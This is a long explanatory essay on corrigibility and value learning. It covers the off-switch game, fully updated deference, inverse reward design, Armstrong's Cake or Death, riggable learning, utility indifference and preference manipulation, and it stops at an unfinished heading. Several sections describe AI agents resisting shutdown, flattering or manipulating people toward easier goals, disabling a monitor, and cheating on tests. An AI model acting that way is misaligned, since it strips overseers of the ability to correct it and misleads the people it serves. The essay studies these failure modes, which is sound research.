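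0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5

The answer is therefore worth up to 2.4 points, and the agent should ask if it loses fewer points than that by asking. In the earlier version of the example, the owner's answer was less reliable and was worth 0.57 points.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. An answer that could not change the agent's choice has no value, so if one option were best under all three candidates, the agent would have no reason to ask which was right, however uncertain it was.

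### Refining an option before choosing it

Good's theorem is about learning facts, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for agents that think harder about what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Each sees two options, sharing it or fighting over it, and considers them equally good. After some thought, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Sharing now splits into two options. Giving the arborist the fruit and the baker the rind is better for both than fighting, and the reverse split is worse for both.

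By the theorem, refining the agent's best option in this way raises its expected utility. Suppose B can be carried out in two equally likely ways, one worth 9.1 and the other 5.1, and the agent has not yet worked out which is which. Choosing B immediately has an expected utility of 7.1, but thinking first lets the agent choose the version worth 9.1.

London and Mohseni make three main assumptions:

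- The agent's present value for an option equals the value it expects to give that option after reflection.
- The agent is uncertain enough about the refined versions that an exact tie between them has probability zero.
- Reflection is free.

Another theorem drops the third assumption. If every round of reflection lowers utility by the same amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should stop when the next round's expected gain is smaller than that loss.

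Learning which candidate is right changes the agent's credences, whereas refinement also gives it new options. This can help even when the agent doesn't know how to weigh its values. Levi would have such an agent consider every possible weighting. London and Mohseni show that refinement sometimes reveals an option that is better on every value, so the agent can choose without weighing its values against each other. But the result's first assumption excludes agents that expect reflection to worsen their judgement, such as people who know they are easily swayed by clever arguments.

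### The off-switch game

The value of information can also give an agent a reason to let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that tries to maximise value for a person but is uncertain about U, the value of its plan to that person. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; announce the plan and wait for the person to decide; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

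| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person who knows U presses the switch only if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good plans without the bad ones. Its incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two moves, is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

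where E is the average over the robot's credences. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose a robot plans to throw away some old papers. It has a credence of 0.8 that they are rubbish and 0.2 that the owner needs them. Throwing them away is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner needs them. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner will stop the robot if they need the papers.

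The robot waits because it treats the owner's decision as evidence about U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever the papers were worth, the shutdown would provide no evidence about U, and the robot would have no reason to allow it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the owner makes the wrong decision with some fixed probability, whether or not the papers matter. The more confident the robot is, the lower the error rate it will tolerate before it bypasses the switch.

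| Credence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

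σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction)

Here s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as U rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

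The agent's incentive to let people switch it off can reasonably be negative. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can do better for them than one that follows their instructions. Part of the agent's usefulness therefore comes from not always obeying.

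Designers could try to make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less valuable to people, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

Later work relaxes their assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have the robot learn from a person's stated preferences, such as how much butter to put in a risotto. The person may choose wrongly between two recipes they like almost equally. They again find that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer.

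### When the candidates are wrong

The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer's mistake prevents this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's values that only the person knows. In 10% of cases, the programmer has also made a sign error, so the system scores the −50 as +54.

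The faulty system is still uncertain only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In the 5% of cases where this is disastrous, it loses 50. The average result is about −1.05, even if everything else goes as well as possible.

An off switch doesn't help, because the system scores shutting down at 0 and expects at least 2 from continuing. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply, since continuing is not bad under any candidate. If the system's hardware forces it to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can.

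Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received leaves it nearly indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if that gives it even a slight advantage. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system would also need a reason to keep the module, which is harder to arrange.

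Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more general reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

### When nothing is left to learn

Even a correctly programmed agent may have a better option than letting people switch it off. In the three-option example, suppose that after switching off the agent, people would pursue the right option themselves but achieve only 80% of its value. Shutdown would then be worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6, compared with 7.1 for choosing B, so the agent would allow shutdown if those were its only two options. But it could also stay on, learn the right candidate by watching people, and then act on it for a value of 9.5. The agent would resist shutdown if learning this way reduced that value by less than 1.9.

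In *updated deference*, Yudkowsky argues that once the agent has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the agent can foresee losing its reason to defer, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

This is good for people if one of the candidates is right, since they get 9.5 instead of 7.6, but it is dangerous if all the candidates are wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that considers only candidates in which people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. The AI wants to know the colour, so it pays attention to people, and it might even let them switch it off if that were the only way to get the colour right. But it can ask them instead, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

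Making the evidence less informative doesn't solve the problem. If people's behaviour revealed nothing about which candidate is right, the agent would have no reason to think people would choose better than the agent would. If people could do well under all the remaining candidates at once, a more capable agent could probably do even better. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the agent averages over it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how such uncertainty can arise. If every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another goal, seeing even a perfectly rational person take one of those actions cannot make the agent certain of the true goal.

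Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision about the switch. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Russell, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Yudkowsky's argument in the 2022 post. He said that the AI could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers had given every better one a credence of zero. If the pool of candidates merely lacked the exact function, and the closest candidate gave people 99.9% of the achievable value, people would still be far better off than without the AI. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action, and that an AI should ask permission for it unless observing is certain to be harmless.

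Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, possibly long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to produce an average far from human values. Even with a perfect rule, the AI would not let people correct it, though it would do the right thing without supervision.

Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the error in the utility function causing only a small loss, which was not true of the formula that left savings out of the household budget. His point about the pool is stronger, because designers can to some extent avoid ruling out good candidates. But people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, which is when the agent's uncertainty is least likely to make it defer.

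### Why averaging is not caution

An agent that averages can be uncertain and still take large risks. Suppose its credences in U1, U2 and U3 are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The table also shows each option's worst score and its largest regret. An option's regret under a given candidate is how far its score falls below that of the best option under that candidate.

| | U1 | U2 | U3 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
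|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.98 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that averages over the candidates picks A, although A is worthless under two of the three. A worst-case rule, which picks the option with the highest worst score, chooses B. So does a regret rule, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

A very low score from one unlikely candidate can still lower an option's average enough that the agent rejects it, as U4's score of −10,000 for B did in the earlier example. But the agent does not avoid an option merely because the candidates score it differently.

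### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that avoids risks its designer did not foresee. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on grass and dirt but does not think about lava, so a robot that follows her reward function exactly as written may drive straight into lava.

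Their robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably picked a function that produces good behaviour in the world where she tested it. Let w be a candidate for her true reward function. The probability that she would write the function r, if w is right, is proportional to

exp(β × V(r, w))

where V(r, w) is the value, according to w, of what the robot would do in the training world if it followed r. As in the model of noisy choice, β measures how reliably she picks a good function. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a credence in each w.

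Turning these quantities into probabilities requires summing over every function Alice might have written, and each term involves solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum by sampling some of the functions. In their other method, the robot works out how it would behave in the training world under Alice's function, then treats this behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

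The training world has no lava, so the value of lava can't affect the robot's behaviour there. Alice's function therefore provides no evidence about how good or bad lava is, even if it gives lava a value of zero, and the robot remains as uncertain about that as before.

Averaging ignores how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 2 points, and the robot thinks that crossing the square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The shortcut scores 2 on average and the long way round scores 0, so a robot that averages takes the shortcut. The shortcut's worst score is −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long way round.

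Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the worst-case rule to a set of candidates sampled according to the robot's credences. The robot can look for the worst candidate for a whole route or for each step separately. The second method is more cautious, because a different candidate can be the worst at each step. It also worked much better in their preliminary tests. They suspect this is because a sample is more likely to contain a pessimistic candidate for each type of terrain than a single candidate that is pessimistic about all of them.

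Unlike averaging, the rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores can change which candidate is the worst. If every candidate gives the starting position a score of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In the preliminary tests, the robot did best when the reference point was the average behaviour that Alice's function produced in training.

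*Inverse Reward Design* tested the robot on simulated maps called Lavaland. In the simpler tests, the robot could identify each type of terrain, including lava. In one of these tests, lava appeared only after training. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but later one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A literal robot could mistake the lava for its target, while the cautious robot went to squares that both sensors identified as the target.

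In the harder tests, the robot saw no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. The designer's function gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted this function directly to the 50 numbers using 1,000 examples. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, so it had to give lava one of those labels.

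The cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal one. When the function used the raw numbers, the results were similar to those of the simpler tests. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The experiment supports combining inference with caution, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, because it had no robot that made the same inferences and then averaged over the candidates. The maps were also small, the reward functions were weighted sums, and the only unfamiliar terrain was dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the unknown square is worth 10, the robot that takes the long way loses 12 points.

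A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), went back to averaging. The designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot combines them as evidence about the true one. This helps if the environments together cover everything that matters. A robot that never encountered lava in training would still have to rely on its starting credences.

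### What each rule gives up

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each candidate is. It would still choose B over A if the agent's credence in U1 were 0.999, and would almost certainly lose 3 points by doing so. With a large pool, nearly every action is terrible according to some candidate, so the agent may do nothing useful. Designers can prevent this by excluding unlikely candidates or sampling only a few, but then the agent's behaviour depends on the cutoff or sample size they choose. The rule's choice also depends on the candidates' zero points. For example, adding 10 to every score in U2 and U3 makes it choose A.

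The regret rule doesn't depend on zero points, because it compares each option with the best one under the same candidate. But it does depend on units, so multiplying U1 by four makes the agent choose A. Adding a bad option can also change the agent's choice. Suppose a new option scores 20 under U1 and −100 under the other two candidates. B's largest regret rises from 3 to 13, while A's stays at 10, so the agent switches from B to A even though it doesn't choose the new option.

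The agent could also subtract a penalty for disagreement among the candidates from each action's average score. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a risk-averse policy as one that favours actions whose rewards have low variance across the candidates. In the table above, A's variance is 9 and B's is about 0.22. If the agent subtracts k times the variance from each average, it picks B when k is above about 0.23. This rule uses the credences, but it penalises scores above the average as much as scores below it, and someone has to choose k.

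The rules also differ in how much of its score an agent would give up to learn which candidate is right. With credences of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, learning this raises the average score from 9.0 to 9.8, so an agent that averages would give up to 0.8. An agent that follows the regret rule would give up to 3, because a free answer would eliminate its regret. An agent that follows the worst-case rule would give up nothing. Its worst score is 5 if it chooses B now and still 5 if it asks first, since the answer might be U3. This agent illustrates Neth's first concern, that an AI might not value learning.

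The robot in Lavaland has the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to correcting badly specified goals. But a robot that plans only for the worst case would not accept even a small delay to ask whether the lava square is dangerous or gold, because the worst possible answer is that it is dangerous, and the robot was already going to avoid it.

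## When the agent can influence what it learns to value

An agent that averages over candidate utility functions may refuse to ask a question because the answer might leave it with a goal that is harder to achieve. If it can influence the answer, it may also steer people towards an answer that gives it an easier goal.

### Dewey's footnote

Dewey claims in a footnote to his proposal that an agent cannot purposely raise or lower its credence in any candidate, as long as its probabilities obey the axioms. The three-option example seems to confirm this. When the agent asks its owner about A, its credence in U1 moves from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.3, but the average is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

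What the axioms guarantee in general is

Σ P(o | a) × P(U | a, o) = P(U | a)

where a is an action and the sum runs over every observation o that might follow. The right side is the credence in U given that the agent takes action a, and it can differ from one action to another. The probability of sunburn is higher for people who go to the beach, and this breaks no axiom.

Suppose the agent can describe A so flatteringly that the owner is certain to approve, but its evidence rule treats this approval like an honest answer. Flattery is then certain to raise its credence in U1 from 0.6 to 0.8, which brings A's average to 8.0. Asking honestly is worth only 7.67, so the agent flatters, even though its credences still add up to 1 after every history. If the rule discounted flattered approval, as it should discount bribed praise, the agent would do better to ask honestly.

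The footnote therefore holds if the agent's actions don't affect which function is right and its evidence rule accounts for how those actions affect what it observes. It can fail if the designers simply attach credences to histories, as Dewey's formula allows.

*Value learners & wireheading* uses a sandwich-delivery drone to illustrate the issue. The customer is either at home or at work, and the drone gives equal credence to two utility functions, one for each address. It can find out where the customer is for a small loss of utility. Like the agent that can ask its owner about A, it sees a benefit in finding out only if it judges its plans by the credences it will have afterwards.

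But judging plans this way gives the drone a reason to influence those credences. Suppose the customer's home is next to the sandwich shop and the right address is wherever the customer is at lunchtime. The drone could avoid a trip across town by luring the customer home with a false message.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong uses a thought experiment, based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, to show how an agent can come to avoid learning about values. The agent gives equal credence to two candidate utility functions. One awards a point for each cake the agent bakes, and the other awards a point for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask first, and the answer will settle which candidate is right.

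In the naive version, the agent thinks the two answers equally likely but judges its later acts by its present credences. After "cake" it would bake a cake, which it scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After "death" it would cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

The formula behind this choice weights each candidate u by P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the action. This probability is 0.5 for both candidates, whichever answer the agent later hears. The formula should use P(C(u) | w), the probability in the particular world that results. In the world where the agent hears "cake", a cake is worth 1, and in the world where it hears "death", three deaths are worth 3. Asking is then worth 2, so the agent asks.

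The sophisticated version uses the correct formula, but the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5. So it avoids the question even though it already knows the answer. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If the agent could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 points to get someone to say "cake".

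The error here is in the credences used in the formula. The agent is certain what it would hear if it asked, but in the world where it doesn't ask, P(C(u) | w) is still 0.5.

Bayes' rule rules out this combination for ordinary facts. An agent that knows tomorrow's evidence will raise its credence in rain to 0.9 should already have a credence of 0.9. Armstrong requires the same of values. For every candidate u and every action a,

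E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

where E is the average over what the agent may learn. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It allows an answer to move a credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided that the agent thinks the two equally likely. In the sophisticated case, asking is certain to raise the credence in cake from 0.5 to 1, which breaks the condition. An agent that met it would already be certain of cake and would bake one whether or not it asked.

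The condition is still too weak, because an agent can satisfy it and still have a reason to avoid learning its values. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the harder option, and it will learn which is easier before it has to act. With equal credences, it plans to make three of the easy option, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks a reliable source, it expects to hear that "the moral value is the hard one". It would then make one of the hard option and score 1, so it avoids asking. Asking would still satisfy the condition, because the case is symmetrical between cake and death and the average credence in each stays at 0.5.

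Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be the fact that death is easy. Given h, an agent that asked would have zero credence that death is the right thing to value. The stronger condition requires an agent that didn't ask to have zero credence in this too, so it gains nothing by not asking.

| Case | Ask | Don't ask | Ask, after correction | Don't ask, after correction |
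|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "The moral value is the hard one" | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that meets the stronger condition, and he suspected that designers might have to limit the condition to certain facts to make it usable.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalises these cases to any process that turns an agent's history into probabilities for reward functions. These reward functions score complete histories, so they serve as candidate utility functions.

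A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probability. The process is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy, from any point in the agent's history.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in, so that its history matters only as evidence about the environment:

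P(R | H) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | H)

Here R is a reward function, H is a complete history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. A process that cannot be written this way is influenceable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change which environment the agent started in. The converse is not true in general. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The banker function gives 10 points and the doctor function gives 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

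- If the parents are sure to agree, and the child only has to find out on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the result depends on whom the child asks.
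- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing a parent.

Riggable learning can lead to choices that are bad by every standard the agent is considering. Suppose asking the mother scores one point lower than asking the father under both the banker function and the doctor function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point that follows from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice, and that any riggable process would lead to one if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

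Unriggable learning has problems too. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps the rewards because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition would exclude this, because the swap changes which reward function the agent will have if the coin lands heads.

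Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Over a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance because the proof may use reward functions that nobody had in mind. In the second version of the child's problem, for example, the reward function for a family in which both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

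One experiment tested a version of the example on a small grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, and it lost 0.1 for each step. It could visit the father, who was close, or the mother, who was farther away. Until it asked one of them, it gave each function a credence of 1/2. A second agent used the answer the mother would give if asked, whether or not it visited her. The table shows both agents' scores, judged by the mother's answer.

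| Parents' answers | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Sure to agree, on either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

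The second row repeats the sophisticated Cake or Death problem. The first agent scores 4.9 by its own calculation because it still gives the banker function a credence of 1/2. The grid is tiny, but the agent learned to avoid its parents by trial and error, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without anyone programming it to do so.

### Values as facts the agent cannot change

Designers can avoid these problems by making the right utility function depend on something the agent can't control. For example, the drone's rule could refer to where the customer was when they placed the order, which no false message can change.

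This requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers who remove the incentive to manipulate also lose an easy way to correct their own mistakes. Designers would also have to define terms such as "parent" and "asking" precisely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that uninfluenceable learning can take a lot of computation. An agent that learns this way may still seek more information as a means to its goal, including information people would rather keep private.

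A counterfactual question can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Armstrong and colleagues return to the idea of a goal in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever someone will write there in an hour, it can write the message itself. If the goal is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing a message gains it nothing, because its own message is no evidence of what that person would have written. Formally, the designers choose a default policy π and let

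P(R | μ) = Σ P(H | π, μ) × P(R | H)

with the sum taken over complete histories. The agent uses what it would have learned in its environment by following π, whatever it actually does. The second agent on the grid worked this way, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother.

The choice of default policy matters, and the method limits people's control. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband. It loses a point for serving someone without one, for asking to see ID, or if a human finds that it made a mistake, but humans check only 1% of customers. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

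The designers could instead reward the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had followed a default policy of checking everyone's ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But if a manager takes a wristband away from a drunk adult, the reward for serving that customer doesn't change, because it depends on what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this method is unsuitable when people need actual control over the agent. They also describe a version that counts drinks only for customers whom a human happens to check, but this version needs a random event that the robot cannot influence.

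*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a simpler remedy: the agent predicts how its values will change using a model that omits its own influence on the people who correct it. The post's test for a design is whether the agent would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains, and an agent using this model would not. However, the agent has to plan with a model that ignores effects it could otherwise foresee, which the post concedes is a "weird doublethink".

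### Indifference to a change of values

Armstrong's other approach drops the average. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. Normally it would try to block the signal if it expected to do badly by u afterwards. To prevent this, the designers add constants to the new function, so that after the switch the agent maximises

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

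The first expectation is the agent's expected score on v after switching, and the second is its expected score on u if the signal failed. The designers give the signal a tiny chance of failing permanently so that the second expectation is well defined.

Suppose the agent expects 3 points from u if it never switches and 1 point from v if it switches. The constants add 2 points when it switches, so it expects 3 either way. If it manipulated people into choosing an easier v, worth 10 points, the constants would subtract 7 and it would still expect 3. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u before the switch and v after it, and gains nothing by preventing or encouraging the change.

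The agent also gains nothing by making the change in its values go well. It would destroy any amount of what it will later value for a slight gain in what it values now. It has no reason to preserve the equipment that receives the signal or to find out what people want, and it might build other agents that cannot receive a signal. Designers could add a motive to learn, but that would upset the balance that the constants create.

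*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a newer way to make an agent accept changes to its goal. In one example, a robot must cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can first detour to press a button that disables such requests. Hudson lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to make the detour. He then scores each action as if the robot would refuse every request, and adds a small bonus if it actually accepts them.

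Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting requests scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1, so the robot goes straight and accepts requests. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request even if none comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

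Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't include preserving itself. The proof relies on accurate predictions of what each action would achieve if the robot refused requests. Other ways of blocking updates must also have at least a small disadvantage, or the robot would have no reason to avoid them.

He also tested the idea on three language models, which had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When it described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, which is expected because the method is meant to make an agent accept correction,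 not to improve its original goal. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on such a goal.

### When people's preferences change

An agent that cannot distort its evidence about what people value may still be able to change the people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with eating habits that would have horrified her at the start.

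In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state" that includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state. For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions. If the person's average reward after a permanent change can exceed the best average available without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

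Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him only if he did not start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone for the worse. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

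Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| The person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's initial preferences | They become locked in, even if the person later regrets them |
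| The preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences, and may still change them |
| Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays at once, as with clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
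| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Two of these correspond to remedies for riggable learning. Initial preferences are a fact the agent can't change, and the preferences people would have had without the system are the answer to a counterfactual question. In both cases, the agent can't gain by changing the standard it is judged by, but it may still change people to meet that standard, as it does with Derek.

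Hibbard tries to allow for legitimate change with an agent that updates its utility function as people's values develop, but rejects actions that increase its score by altering those values. The agent detects such actions by comparing how people would rate an outcome after the action with how they would have rated the same outcome before it. This test would catch the system that converts Bob. It might also rule out good music teaching, because pupils learn to enjoy pieces that once bored them.

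The examples of Bob and Derek show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems would. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how they will change, so better learning alone would not remove the problem. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The last objective in the table comes closest to avoiding that decision, because it permits only changes that every version of the person would accept. In Bob's case this leaves nothing for the system to do, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

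## Averages of learned reward models in practice

The closest practical counterpart to Dewey's averaged utility function is an ensemble of reward models. Developers train several reward models on people's comparisons of answers, combine their scores, and then train a language model further to increase the combined score.

An ensemble usually works better than a single reward model, but some errors remain. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that five scoring models together picked slightly better answers than one alone. They also proved that the members' scores cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

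### Training a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the network to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula

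P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. This is the earlier model of noisy choice with two options and β set to 1. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. With scores of 4 and 1, they should prefer it about 95% of the time.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward model could add 100 to the score of every answer to a particular prompt and fit the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless. They therefore add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

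Developers can use the finished reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers with the language model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. They can also train the language model with reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher. They then usually subtract from the score a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from their original values.

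### Over-optimisation

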